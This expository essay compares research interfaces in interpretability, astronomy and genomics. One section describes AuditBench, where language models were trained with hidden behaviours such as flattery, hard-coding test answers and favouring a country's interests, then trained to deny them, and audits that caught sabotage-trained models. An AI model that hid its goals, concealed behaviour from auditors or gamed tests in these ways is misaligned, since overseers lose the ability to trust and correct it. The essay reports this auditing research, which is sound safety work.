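These limits have probably loosened since. Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, announced interp-engine, the software that now runs Neuronpedia's models. He reports that it has more than 40 times the throughput of a standard library on one large model. He says this speed allows Neuronpedia to raise its rate limits and accept longer texts, but he gives no new figures for either. The software is open source, so a group with its own GPUs can run it without an hourly limit.

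Researchers also influence the limits. Neuronpedia added the Llama model "by popular demand", in time for authors to answer reviewers at ICLR, a machine learning conference. At least some researchers had a question before Neuronpedia offered the model.

### DeepDecipher

*DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) was an early resource with both an API and web pages, and it collected the output of three existing methods for studying neurons. It included the texts from Neuroscope that activate each neuron most strongly for 25 models, and GPT-4's neuron labels for two. The third method, Neuron to Graph, replaces tokens in such texts one at a time to find which tokens the neuron's activation depends on. At publication, *DeepDecipher* included Neuron to Graph results for only one model.

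Each request specified the model, data type, layer and neuron, much as Neuronpedia's requests do now. Garde and colleagues measured at least 56 requests per second, limited mainly by their own connection speed. At that rate, a program could fetch the texts that most strongly activate each of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 neurons in 11 minutes. An API that returns one neuron at a time can therefore support a study of every neuron, if the server is fast and its owner allows that many requests.

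DeepDecipher could also return a complete list of the neurons linked to a token. In a six-layer model, the list had 1,976 neurons for "the", 254 for "he", 126 for "she" and 4 for "dream". Neuronpedia's ranked searches don't give a count like this.

The search interface made it easy to count neurons, and Garde and colleagues used it to do so. They found 20 neurons for "love", 9 for "happy", 3 for "hate" and none for "morose", and offered such counts as a rough measure of how specifically the model represents emotions. They also found none for "hola" and seven for "hello", which they took as a sign that the training data was mostly English. They may be right, but interpreting the counts takes more work than getting them. "Love" is a far more common word than "morose", and because the search accepts only single tokens, a word that the model splits into pieces could return nothing even if several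 neurons respond to it.

Neuronpedia has since taken over this role. Its API dates from March 2024, and DeepDecipher already had one in 2023, although Neuronpedia describes its own as the world's first for interpretability. The DeepDecipher paper also lists an API for OpenAI's neuron labels.

### An auditing test for AI agents

An AI agent, a language model that calls tools and chooses its own next step, can decide which feature to examine, whereas a script requests what its author specified. How an agent uses a tool therefore matters in the same way as a person's habits do.

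Most of the evidence comes from auditing, the search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) introduced three auditing agents, including an investigator with chat and data analysis tools. Human teams had already tried to find a hidden objective in an auditing game. An agent can play the same game repeatedly because it starts each time without knowing the answer, which people can't do once they have learned it.

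Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used this advantage to compare tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using only examples of good concealment for half of them and also penalising confessions for the other half.

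The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses about the target's hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any were correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each target in each of 13 configurations, or 896 audits per configuration.

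Three of the tools changed how the target wrote. In text completion, the target continued a plain passage outside the chat format. In user sampling, it wrote the user's next message, and prefilling supplied the first words of the target's answer. Each tool came in a basic form, in which the agent had to think of every input, and a "scaffolded" form, in which another language model wrote a varied set of inputs, ran them all and gave the agent all the results.

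| Tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling (basic) | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion (scaffolded) | 58.0% |
| User sampling (scaffolded) | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (scaffolded) | 51.6% |

The basic and scaffolded versions of the tools query the same target in the same way, but the basic ones did not improve on chat alone, while scaffolded text completion succeeded in about 200 more audits. This is unusually direct evidence that the form of access matters. Not all of the gain comes from the interface, since the scaffolded versions also had suggestions from a second model and more computing time. The gain was concentrated in models trained on documents. For the hardest targets, which were trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

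### Good evidence that did not help

AuditBench's interpretability tools included one based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It ran 50 general prompts through the target model, took the 50 strongest features at each token, and removed the tokens where a language model found no common theme among those features. The agent therefore received a filtered list of feature labels and had no feature pages to browse.

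SAE labels helped the auditing agent in one case that Sheshadri and colleagues describe in detail. The target model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE labels, some of which concerned regulation and AI governance. However, the target was among the 12 models on which the researchers had developed their tools, and the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 audits with each of three other tools. Across all the targets, SAEs provided little benefit for any type of training.

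The researchers also tested the tools without an agent. A language model read a tool's output and judged whether it contained enough information to identify the behaviour, as Sheshadri and colleagues explain in a blog post. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often left useful tools unused. In two thirds of the audits where they had basic text completion, they never called it. When they could prefill the target model's response, they often supplied words it would probably have written anyway.

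Some tools also led agents away from better ideas. The clearest example is Petri, an automated auditor that tries many scenarios on a model. The agent could read summaries of 50 Petri conversations from a standard set of scenarios, largely about opportunities for sabotage. When auditing the same targets, agents that read the summaries asked about a third as many questions of their own as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. With the summaries, agents identified models that agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 with chat alone. But for models that secretly prioritise animal welfare, successes fell from 60 to 37.

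Agents could also miss the answer when they had the right evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, and its SAE labels mentioned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Readers of a list of labels have to think of the explanation themselves, which is much harder than recognising a correct one.

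Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents improve. That seems likely, since models far stronger than Haiku 4.5 are now available. A person working with an agent may also supply the missing hypothesis. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person and an agent working together identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. This test was easier than AuditBench because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour.

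### Interpretability tools for agents

Developers of interpretability software have begun to design for agents. NDIF provides instruction files that teach the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI Codex how to use NNsight. Lin expects people to use the interp-engine library through agents, and hopes they will only need to add one sentence to a prompt telling the agent to use it. The library names 34 places where a program can read or change a model's activations, and these names are the same from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. An agent can therefore repeat an experiment on another model without working out how that model's code is organised.

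In *you and your research agent*, the interpretability company Goodfire recommends giving agents a notebook, a document in which code runs piece by piece and earlier results stay in memory. Goodfire calls this its biggest lesson from using agents for research. Most agents run separate scripts, so they have to reload the model for each new attempt. In a notebook, the agent loads the model once and can then try a second or third definition of the same property without reloading it. A person gets the same advantage from downloading data instead of using a website.

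### Reading every page

Agents could make it affordable to read every feature's page. Suppose a page contains 2,000 tokens and a language model costs $1 per million tokens. An agent could then read all 16,384 pages of one SAE for about $33, while a person spending a minute on each page would need 273 hours. Reading the pages for 30 million features, roughly the number in Gemma Scope, would cost $60,000.

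In a sense, automatic labelling already does this. An agent can improve on it by asking a specific question, such as whether the feature responds mainly to one word, instead of asking for a general description. But it still has only the examples on the page, which can mislead an agent too.

Small error rates also matter more when an agent reads everything. Suppose 1% of the 16,384 features, about 164, are one-word features. An agent that finds all of these but wrongly accepts 2% of the others will also list about 324 false ones, so about two thirds of its list will be wrong. A person could discover this by checking 50 entries from the list, and should do so before publishing a percentage.

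A less hopeful possibility is that agents will repeat an interface's defaults, only faster. The audits with Petri support this, since a standard set of scenarios shifted many agents' questions in the same direction. Example code could have a similar effect. Neuronpedia's documentation uses Gemma 2 2B in its examples of both a record request and a steering request, and an agent that copies them will start with that model unless its user names another. If hundreds of researchers use the same few agents with the same instruction files, their choices may become more alike than if each had learned the tool separately. AuditBench did not test this, because all its agents were the same model and none could choose which model to study.

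An AI agent told to check every feature for a stated property can write a loop that does so, however many features there are. It can also write the script that scans a bulk download, which removes one obstacle for a group with no programmer. When the task is open-ended, the agent has to decide when it has looked enough, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often called even a useful tool only five to ten times before they went back to ordinary chat.

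## Astronomy: what two decades of query logs show

SkyServer is the public website of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS), which photographed a large part of the northern sky through five colour filters. Its operators have logged every query from people and programs since the site opened in 2001, so the logs show which questions users asked. The first release listed 14 million objects, mostly stars and galaxies, which is about a quarter of the number of entries Neuronpedia had in early 2025. Visitors could open a page for a single object, much as Neuronpedia users can for a single feature, but they could also query all 14 million objects at once.

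### Twenty questions

In the 1990s, Alexander Szalay, an astronomer at Johns Hopkins University, was responsible for building the survey's archive. He asked Jim Gray, a database researcher at Microsoft, for help. *Jim Gray, Astronomer* recounts that Gray requested the twenty most important questions astronomers wanted their data to answer, and promised to design the system based on them.

*Where the Rubber Meets the Sky* (Gray and Szalay, 2004) describes the list of questions as a contract between the two professions. With the tools of the time, each question would have taken a week or more to program and another week to run. The new database had to let an astronomer ask any of them in less than an hour and get the answer within minutes. Some questions concerned one spot in the sky, such as which galaxies lie within an arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) of a given point. Others concerned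 the whole survey, such as which objects are asteroids or which stars have rare colours.

The team kept using the list as a performance test long after the design was finished. For each major release, they fixed the software or bought better hardware until each of the twenty questions ran in ten minutes or less. Other archives copied the design about ten times. Groups that drew up their own lists typically kept about half of the original questions and added ten new ones. Questions that a few people chose in the 1990s therefore stayed fast for years, while other questions were fast only if they happened to need the same columns and indexes.

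The site was first intended for schoolchildren. The SDSS project was reluctant to switch to the kind of database Gray recommended, so he and Szalay put an educational website on top of their own database. They got the idea when Szalay's 13-year-old son told them that no self-respecting schoolkid would use their first interface. By 2002 the database had proved so robust that the team converted the survey's existing archive to it.

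### What the designers prepared in advance

The database's central table has one row for each object and about 400 columns, including the object's position, size and brightness in each filter. *Data Mining the SDSS SkyServer Database* (Gray, Szalay and colleagues, 2002) explains the design and reports how long each of the twenty questions took. Reading the whole table took about three minutes. To avoid this, the designers added indexes, which are sorted copies of a few popular columns. Scanning an index took 18 seconds or less, so a question about colours took perhaps a tenth as long as one that needed a column outside the indexes.

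The spatial index makes it quick to search near a point. It divides the sky into eight triangles, each of those into four smaller ones, and so on for twenty levels. The small triangles inside a larger one have consecutive numbers. To find the objects in a circle, the server works out which triangles cover it and reads only the objects in those ranges of numbers.

The neighbours table lists, for every object, all the others within half an arcminute. It has 111 million rows, about eight per object. The designers needed it for questions about pairs of objects, such as the search for gravitational lenses. A gravitational lens is a massive object whose gravity makes one distant galaxy appear as two images with the same colours. Searching for lenses with the table took about 150 million comparisons and 15.5 minutes. Comparing all pairs among 14 million objects would take 98 trillion comparisons,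 or roughly 20 years at the same speed.

| Question | What the server reads | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies within one arcminute of a point | A few ranges of the spatial index | 0.19 seconds |
| Star-like objects with rare colours | An index of brightness in five filters | 53 seconds |
| Slow-moving asteroids | The whole object table | 162 seconds |
| Possible gravitational lenses | The neighbours table and an index | 15.5 minutes |

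The question about rare colours requires a population-level analysis. The query rounds the differences in brightness between neighbouring filters to whole numbers, which sorts the stars into 15,528 groups. The 140 largest groups contain 99% of the stars, and the query keeps the groups with fewer than 500 members. An astronomer looking at a single star's page could not tell that its colours were rare without figures for all the others, as with the unusual neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found.

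The public server originally limited each query to 1,000 records or 30 seconds of computation, according to *The SDSS SkyServer* (Szalay, Gray and colleagues, 2001). By Gray and colleagues' timings, only six of the twenty questions would have finished within both limits. Anyone with a query that exceeded the limits had to run a private copy of the server. By 2006 the operators had raised the limits to 100,000 rows and ten minutes, enough for most of the twenty questions.

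### The asteroid query

The telescope photographed each patch of sky through its five filters in turn, over about five minutes. A slow asteroid moves slightly between exposures, so it appears as a row of coloured dots. The survey's software recognised such objects and recorded each one's speed, so finding them requires only a condition on the speed columns. The query returned 1,303 candidates.

A fast asteroid leaves a separate streak in each filter, and the streaks are so far apart that the software recorded them as different objects. No column in the database connects them. A colleague had already searched the survey's files for fast asteroids with a 12-page script that ran for three days, and challenged Gray's team to do the same search with the database.

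Their query looked for two elongated objects, one brightest in the red filter and the other in the green, that were similar in brightness and no more than four arcminutes apart. That distance is eight times the limit of the neighbours table, so the query had to compare the object table with itself, within the same strip of sky. It ran in about ten minutes and found three fast asteroids. The team then spent ten minutes building an index with the right columns, which cut the query's running time to less than a minute.

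They had spent a long day working out what the data meant and writing the query. They then found more fast-moving objects by changing the thresholds. Gray and colleagues write that when a query takes three days and hundreds of lines of code, "one asks questions cautiously".

Gray and Szalay's later account gives different figures, 20 pages for the script and 30 minutes for the query, so the query was between about 140 and 430 times as fast, depending on the account. But the colleague had asked the question before the database could answer it, and the query's logic came from the script. The speed mattered most afterwards, when trying ten sets of thresholds took less than two hours with the query instead of the month it would have taken with the script.

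In another of the team's stories, queries helped determine which objects the telescope observed. Only about 1% of the objects had a spectrum, a detailed measurement of their light that gives a good estimate of distance. A program trained on those objects estimated distance for the rest from their colour. The training data had only three examples of one kind of galaxy. In one evening, the team wrote queries to choose about 1,000 more and to plan the metal plates that would collect their light. Two months later the team had the spectra, and the program became much more accurate for those galaxies.

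Gray and Szalay believe that getting answers in minutes changes the kinds of questions people ask, but they say their evidence on the benefits is anecdotal. The people in these anecdotes had built the database and knew it better than most users did.

### Robots and people

*SkyServer Traffic Report* (Singh, Gray and colleagues, 2006) analysed the logs from April 2001 to July 2006. Users sent about 16 million queries in that period, not counting automatic checks of the site, in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. To see which queries were variants of each other, the researchers replaced every number with "#", so that a search for galaxies brighter than magnitude 17 and one for galaxies brighter than 18 had the same template.

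The researchers classified a session as a robot's if it reused the same templates more than about four times each. For human sessions, the table counts only templates that returned data.

| | Robots | People |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,900 | 85,000 |
| Queries | 15.7 million | 412,000 |
| Templates | 12,000 | 74,000 |

Robots sent 97% of the queries, but people used six times as many templates. Ranking research topics by number of queries would therefore mainly show what a few thousand programs were doing. The contrast is partly due to the definition of a robot, which includes any session with few templates. Singh and colleagues had first tried to identify programs by the pauses between requests, expecting a program's pauses to be more regular than a person's, but they found the same pattern in both. Each robot's queries also came from a person who wrote one query and put it in a loop.

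In the session with the most requests, a program counted the objects in one small patch of sky per request, about 2.4 million times over 140 hours. Singh and colleagues comment that there are better ways to ask this. One of the original twenty questions is very similar, and a single query answered it for 7,604 patches in 20 seconds. Perhaps the programmer didn't know how to group results by patch, or was working around the limit on rows, since even a limit of 100,000 would have split 2.4 million counts into at least 24 queries. An astronomer would call all these requests one question, about how objects are spread across the sky.

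Many of the other counts may have been preparation for a larger query rather than questions about numbers. *Facilitating SQL Query Composition and Analysis* (2020) reports that SDSS users are advised to start with a count so that they know how large the result will be before they wait for it. When Gray and colleagues wrote the twenty queries, they also counted rows or looked at the first ten results before building the full query.

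Loops could also slow the site for everyone. *Jim Gray, Astronomer* describes a program that sent a query every ten seconds, although each took more than ten seconds to run. Gray changed the server to show that user a message asking them to contact him, and the queries stopped immediately. The user was a graduate student in Tokyo, and Gray reassured them that it was fine to use the system and to send an email.

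### Why human SQL use levelled off

The website's page views grew by 75% a year, but SQL use levelled off after about the first year, at around 30,000 queries a month. Of the 74,000 query templates users wrote, 91% were simple selections of rows that met some conditions, sometimes with sorting.

One explanation is that SQL was too hard. Szalay, Gray and colleagues called it a barrier to wider use, since writing a query required a good understanding of astronomy, SQL and this database. They thought a visual tool for composing queries would help. If they were right, an easier interface would have led people to ask more questions.

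Another possibility is that the astronomers who wanted SQL had all found it within a year. The world has only about 15,000 professional astronomers, but the pages also attracted students and curious visitors, whose numbers could keep growing. In that case an easier interface would have made little difference to research. A third possibility is that people who became good at SQL started writing loops, and Singh and colleagues then counted them as robots. The logs aren't enough to settle this, because most users were anonymous and their internet addresses could change from day to day.

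New data releases had a clearer effect. Queries to each release rose sharply soon after it came out and fell when the next one did, although one site copying much of the database caused the largest spike. The operators kept every old release online unchanged, so an astronomer can rerun an old query and get the same result. In 2006 the first full release was still getting about 40,000 queries a month. Cho and colleagues could not reproduce old results this way with Neuronpedia's data, because a later export had ten tokens per feature instead of twenty.

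A longer study followed in 2014. *Ten Years of SkyServer I* describes assembling more than ten years of web and SQL logs, and *Ten Years of SkyServer II* concludes that the survey had an impressive reach among researchers and the public. By 2018 users had sent 364 million SQL queries (Szalay 2018, *From SkyServer to SciServer*), up from about 21 million in mid-2006. If robots still sent 97% of them, the increase mainly reflects more programs running.

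### What astronomers did with the results

Many astronomers began their analysis after the server returned their data, so the query logs don't record it. Szalay, Gray and colleagues noticed that "normal" astronomers used simple SQL to extract a subset of the data, then analysed it on their own computers with their own tools.

The size of the results supports this. Gray and colleagues also tested some queries that astronomers had written for another SDSS archive. Of the 14 they timed, eight returned more than 100,000 rows, compared with only three of the original twenty questions. One of the 14 returned more than five million. That is too many to read, so these astronomers must have planned further work on the results. We therefore can't infer much about the complexity of the research from the fact that 91% of templates were simple selections, because an astronomer studying how galaxies cluster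 could have started with the same query as one making a poster.

The operators responded to this habit with CasJobs, a service that runs long queries in a queue and saves the results in a personal database on the server, where users can work on them without downloading them. Szalay explains that the server could produce a few million rows in 10 seconds, but sending them over the internet took several minutes.

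CasJobs was still used mostly for simple selections. Singh and colleagues counted 59,000 valid jobs, of which 85% were simple selections and about 9,000 were longer programs with several steps. This is some evidence that a new interface doesn't quickly change how people work, but only 537 people had used CasJobs by then, and ten of them submitted 57% of the jobs. By 2018 it had more than 8,000 registered users.

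### Sample queries and a failed lesson

The site might never have offered SQL to the public. Early on, the team moved away from relying only on web forms, which let users change the numbers in a search but not the search itself. About a year later, they visited the National Center for Biotechnology Information, which runs the main American genetics databases. Its director, David Lipman, showed them an article arguing that forms designed by programmers limit the science people can do. The team then opened the database to any SQL query, although many people warned that no astronomer would want to write one.

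To teach SQL, they published the twenty original questions in plain English, each with its query and about a page of explanation. According to Szalay, astronomers looked for the query closest to what they wanted, copied it, ran it, and changed it step by step. By 2006 there were more than 50 sample queries, and Singh and colleagues suspected that these had skewed their statistics.

The twenty questions thus also affected research by giving users queries to copy. SQL places almost no limit on what a user can ask, but a beginner who starts from a sample query is likely to keep its choice of columns and its definition of a galaxy. The samples may not have influenced much beyond such details, since the astronomers Szalay describes had a goal before they picked one. Comparing users' query templates with the published samples could show how far users moved away from them over time.

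Users' habits also led the designers to change the database. The designers had written special functions for finding objects near a point, and programs called the most popular one millions of times. Many people ignored these functions and searched a rectangle instead, and about 10,000 of the human templates gave a minimum and maximum for each of the two sky coordinates. Singh and colleagues admit that they failed to "teach" users the functions, so they added an index that made rectangle searches fast too.

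The popularity of searches by position is also weak evidence that the spatial index created demand for them, because astronomers wanted to search by position before SkyServer made it quick. About a quarter of the twenty questions already involved objects close together in the sky, and the team built the spatial tools for that reason.

### Green Peas

Some discoveries began with people looking at one object at a time. In Galaxy Zoo, which Szalay's team helped launch in 2007, more than 200,000 volunteers judged the shapes of nearly a million SDSS galaxies from pictures. One person spending a minute on each galaxy would have needed about eight years of full-time work.

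Volunteers also used SkyServer to look into galaxies that interested them, and Szalay says this led to published research in two cases. One was the discovery of the Green Peas. Volunteers were classifying galaxies by shape for Galaxy Zoo, but some noticed small, round, bright green objects and began collecting them on the project's forum. Carolin Cardamone and colleagues then searched the survey's database for objects with similar colours. Their paper, *Galaxy Zoo Green Peas* (2009), describes a sample of 251, most of them compact galaxies forming stars very quickly.

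The pictures' colour scheme helped the volunteers notice the Peas. Hot oxygen in these galaxies gives off strong light at one wavelength, which the expansion of the universe stretches into the range of the survey's red filter. SkyServer's pictures show light from that filter as green. Hardly any other galaxies look green, so the Peas stood out even to people without training in astronomy.

The object table already listed the brightness of every Pea in each filter. A query like the one for stars with rare colours might have found the Peas without volunteers if it had been run on galaxies. But it would also have returned measurement errors and other oddities, and someone would still have had to look at the pictures to see that one group belonged together. The volunteers could not have established from a forum thread how common the Peas were, because people post what catches their eye. For that,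 Cardamone and colleagues needed the query, which applied the same colour rule to every galaxy.

### Gaia and Rubin

Newer surveys have kept SkyServer's open query language. Gaia, a European satellite, measured the positions of nearly two billion stars, and its archive accepts queries in a version of SQL with added functions for sky positions. Registered users can also store their own tables on the archive's server, as they can in CasJobs.

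The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile released its first preview of data in June 2025. Scientists with access rights can use a web portal, send queries from their own programs, or write code in notebooks that run next to the data. The planners of Rubin's sky survey studied the SkyServer logs when they designed its data services, so the astronomers who extracted subsets in 2003 and analysed them on their own computers had some influence on these options.

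Rubin's designers also planned public alerts, which go out within a minute or two of the telescope detecting a change in the sky. There can be millions in a night, too many to read, so astronomers rely on services that filter them. An astronomer who wants to point another telescope at an exploding star while it is still brightening has to write the filter before the star explodes.

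## Genomics: from single gene records to queries over the whole genome

Geneticists had to assemble their main database from work that laboratories had already published, whereas one team planned SkyServer around the data from one telescope. By the late 1970s, many laboratories were reading short stretches of DNA, the molecule whose four chemical letters carry a cell's instructions, and printing the letters in journals. Walter Goad began a collection at Los Alamos in 1979, and in 1982 the US National Institutes of Health supported its expansion into GenBank, according to *Bioinformatic curation and alignment of genotyped hepatitis B virus (HBV) sequence data*. The database then doubled in size about every 18 months and had 188 million entries by October 2015.

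### From text files to linked records

Early GenBank was a set of plain text files, or flat files, with one entry for each published sequence. Each entry gave the organism, the article, the position of any known genes and the sequence. This suited a biologist who already knew which gene they wanted. But if two laboratories had each sequenced half of a gene, the database had two entries and little to connect them. To find every entry about one kind of protein, a program had to read all the text, and it would miss any entry where the staff had used a different name.

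In the late 1980s GenBank's staff moved the data into a relational database, a set of tables connected by shared identifiers, so that one query could combine facts from several tables. The National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) released the first version of its search system, Entrez, on CD-ROM in 1991. As *search GenBank* describes, Entrez linked records across databases of DNA sequences, protein sequences and scientific abstracts. Someone reading about a gene could go straight to the protein it encodes and then to the literature. These links led to records a biologist was likely to want, unlike Neuronpedia's "Next" button, which leads to an unrelated feature.

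### What the historians can show

Hallam Stevens argues in *Life Out of Sequence* (2013), a history of bioinformatics, that these formats carried assumptions about biology. A flat file suited research on one gene at a time. Relational tables made it practical to ask about many genes together. NCBI's links suited a biology in which a sequence matters mainly for its relations to other sequences, proteins and articles.

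Bruno Strasser, in *Collecting Experiments* (2019), gives more weight to the people who supplied the data. Experimenters had little reason to share sequences they were still studying. Journals largely solved this by making authors submit them before publication. Strasser also describes how Margaret Dayhoff, who had published an atlas of protein sequences since 1965, lost the contract for the new national database, partly because she restricted how others could redistribute her collection. In his account, rules about credit and ownership mattered as much as file formats.

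Both historians explain how a database could change research, but neither can isolate its effect. Automated sequencing machines arrived in the same years, followed by the Human Genome Project, and these would have turned attention to whole genomes whatever file format the databases used. Research also changed the database, since GenBank's staff abandoned flat files partly because biologists were producing more sequences than the old system could handle.

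Biologists had also compared sequences before GenBank made it easy. In 1983 Russell Doolittle checked a newly sequenced human growth factor against a collection he kept himself, and found that it closely resembled a cancer-causing gene from a monkey virus. This suggested that some cancer genes work by imitating the body's own growth signals. Few biologists then had a collection like his, and public databases probably mattered more for letting thousands of other people ask his question than for creating it.

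### BLAST and the question of resemblance

NCBI's David Lipman, whose advice helped persuade the SkyServer team to allow open queries, was one of five researchers who introduced BLAST in 1990. BLAST searches a database for the sequences most similar to a given one. An exact comparison with every entry was too slow for routine use, so BLAST first looks for short matches.

The program splits a protein query into overlapping "words" of three amino acids, the units that make up proteins. It lists every word similar enough to one of these, scans the database for the listed words, and extends each promising match in both directions until the score stops improving. This can miss a distant relative that contains none of the listed words, but it is many times faster than the exact method.

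Each result comes with an E-value, the number of matches at least as good that a search of this size would produce by chance:

E = m × n / 2^S

In this formula, m is the length of the query, n is the length of the database, and S is the match's score in bits. Suppose a protein of 300 amino acids has a match with a score of 40 bits. In a database of one million amino acids, the match has an E-value of about 0.0003, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In a database of one billion, the same match has an E-value of 0.27, and few biologists would trust it. A larger database contains more possible relatives of the protein, but it also makes a weak match less convincing.

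Once this search took minutes, "what does this sequence resemble?" became the usual first question about a new gene, and it is often a very good one. CRISPR, now known as a gene-editing tool, was first noticed as puzzling repeats in bacterial DNA. In 2005 three groups reported that the DNA between the repeats matched DNA from viruses and other invaders, which suggested that bacteria used it as a record of past infections. Experiments confirmed the idea in 2007. Researchers could not have found this link by studying the repeats alone, because the matching sequences were in the records of other organisms.

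The search works best for genes with well-studied relatives. When a gene has no good match, the researcher learns little about it, which may contribute to the neglect of understudied genes. Errors can also spread, because a biologist who names a new gene after its best match adds a record that someone else may later match. A wrong name can then pass through several genes without any new experiment. Automatic labels for features are less prone to this because each comes from that feature's own examples. But a model trained on existing labels, like the one Meng and colleagues built, could pass on errors in the same way.

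### One region or every gene

The University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC) launched its Genome Browser in 2001 with a single draft genome, and by 2025 it had more than 4,000, according to *The UCSC Genome Browser database* (2025). The browser draws one stretch of a genome as a horizontal line, with other data in rows called tracks underneath. One track might show the positions of genes, and another might show the places where people's DNA often differs. The two most popular versions of the human genome have over 37,000 tracks. The 2021 edition of the same paper calls the browser a "digital microscope".

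The design works well for questions about a particular location in the genome. A researcher investigating a suspect mutation can see whether it lies inside a gene, whether other species have the same DNA sequence there, and what else is nearby. What is nearby can matter because a stretch of DNA may control the gene beside it.

The browser is much worse for questions about all genes. Humans have about 20,000 genes that encode proteins, so checking them all at one minute each would take about 333 hours. In *Advanced Genomic Data Mining* (2008), Fernández-Suárez and Birney, who worked on the rival browser Ensembl, give examples of questions that need more than "simple browsing". These include how to find a short pattern of letters just before a gene, and how to interpret results from a microarray, a chip that measures the activity of thousands of genes at once.

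UCSC and Ensembl each introduced a tool for such questions in 2004. UCSC's Table Browser gives access to the tables behind the tracks. Users can filter them by value, find where two tracks overlap, and download the result. The 2017 edition of the UCSC paper describes how users can also join related tables, for example to add the names of protein products to a list of genes. Because the Table Browser loads the settings of the page a user was viewing, the user can start with one region and then run the same query on the whole genome.

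Ensembl's tool, EnsMart, later became BioMart. Users build a query by choosing what *The BioMart community portal* calls datasets, filters and attributes, so they don't have to write in a query language. The dataset might be human genes, and the filters might keep only those on chromosome 21 that have a counterpart in mice. The attributes are the columns to return, such as each gene's name and position. The results include every gene that meets the conditions, so researchers can count them, which they can't do with a ranked list of search results.

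Smedley, Haider and colleagues (2009) explain in *BioMart* that biologists without such a tool could cut and paste results between websites, which took too long for large studies, or ask a local specialist to write a program, as many groups did. BioMart's menus saved time for people who could already program, and also let biologists without a programmer run a query over the whole genome. But users could filter only by properties that somebody had put in the menus.

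The view of a single region is still UCSC's most frequently used tool, two decades after the Table Browser appeared. Frequency of use doesn't show how much research concerns single regions, because one table query can cover every gene, and the same researcher may then open twenty regions to check the results. UCSC also offers bulk downloads, an API and direct database access, according to the 2023 edition, so much of the large-scale work takes place outside the browser.

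### An outdated tool in thousands of papers

Whole-genome experiments often produce a list of several hundred genes, which means little by itself. Researchers therefore use enrichment analysis to test whether the list contains unusually many genes from any known pathway (a group of genes that carry out a process together).

Suppose an experiment produces a list of 200 of the 20,000 human genes, and a pathway has 100 genes. By chance, the list would include one gene from the pathway on average. If it includes six, the odds of that many or more by chance are about 1 in 2,000. Now suppose the tool uses old records that assign only 33 genes to the pathway, and the list includes two of them. The odds of two or more by chance are about 4%. That is unremarkable when the tool tests hundreds of pathways, so the pathway drops out of the results even though the experiment is the same.

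Lina Wadi and colleagues surveyed about 3,900 papers from 2015 for *Impact of outdated gene annotations on pathway enrichment analysis* (2016) and found that 67% cited outdated software. The main example was DAVID, a popular website where users paste in a list of genes. Its gene annotations dated from early 2010. In the researchers' tests, outdated software found only 26% of the processes and pathways that current resources found.

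Old records mostly cause missed findings, so the 67% figure does not mean that two thirds of the papers reached false conclusions. Many of the pathways that DAVID did report were probably real. But users would have had trouble noticing the missing results, since a page listing ten plausible pathways doesn't show that there are thirty others. One of the researchers, Jüri Reimand, had developed a competing tool. DAVID's maintainers released an update in 2016.

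Two other studies suggest how much pathway analysis depends on the records. *Re-Annotation Is an Essential Step in Systems Biology Modeling* updated the gene annotations for one microarray and compared the ten most significant pathways before and after. Only two appeared in both lists. On average, the data included 9% of the genes in each of the old top ten pathways and 44.5% of those in each of the new. *Using BioPAX-Parser (BiP) to enrich lists of genes or proteins* found that two enrichment tools gave different results from two others, and suggests that one reason was a version of a pathway database with 108 pathways instead of 139.

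DAVID's users had chosen their experiments before they opened the website, so it probably had little effect on their original questions. But it affected which answers they saw, and so which pathways they were likely to study next.

### Testing whether one trait causes another

People with high cholesterol have more heart disease, but they may also smoke more or exercise less. Mendelian randomization uses inherited genetic differences to separate the effect of cholesterol from the effects of these habits. Children receive one of each parent's two copies of a gene more or less at random, so people with and without a particular variant should have similar habits on average. If a variant raises cholesterol, researchers can check whether it also raises the risk of heart disease.

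The basic calculation is one division:

effect of trait on disease = (variant's effect on disease) / (variant's effect on trait)

If a variant raises cholesterol by 0.2 units and a measure of disease risk by 0.1, the estimated effect of cholesterol on that measure is 0.5 per unit. With several variants, researchers average the estimates and give more weight to the more precise ones.

The result is valid only if the variant affects the trait, is unrelated to other causes of the disease, and influences the disease only through the trait. The last condition often fails. For example, a variant that raises both cholesterol and blood pressure would make cholesterol look more harmful than it is, and software can't fully rule this out.

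The method is valuable when the conditions hold. In 2012 it gave evidence that raising HDL, the "good" cholesterol, does not by itself prevent heart attacks. Trials of drugs that raised HDL also had disappointing results.

The two numbers in the division can come from studies of different people, so a researcher can work from published summaries without medical records. In 2018 Gibran Hemani and colleagues made such summaries available through a single interface, MR-Base, which covered 11 billion associations between variants and traits from 1,673 studies. The database behind it grew into OpenGWAS, which had 14,582 datasets by 2020. A user could pick two traits and get an estimate within minutes.

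If each of the original 1,673 studies had covered a different trait, researchers could have tested about 2.8 million ordered pairs of traits. At the usual 5% threshold, about 140,000 of those tests would look significant even if no trait affected any other. By 2024, journals were publishing thousands of papers a year on the method. Many were careful, but for many others researchers just ran standard software on another pair of traits.

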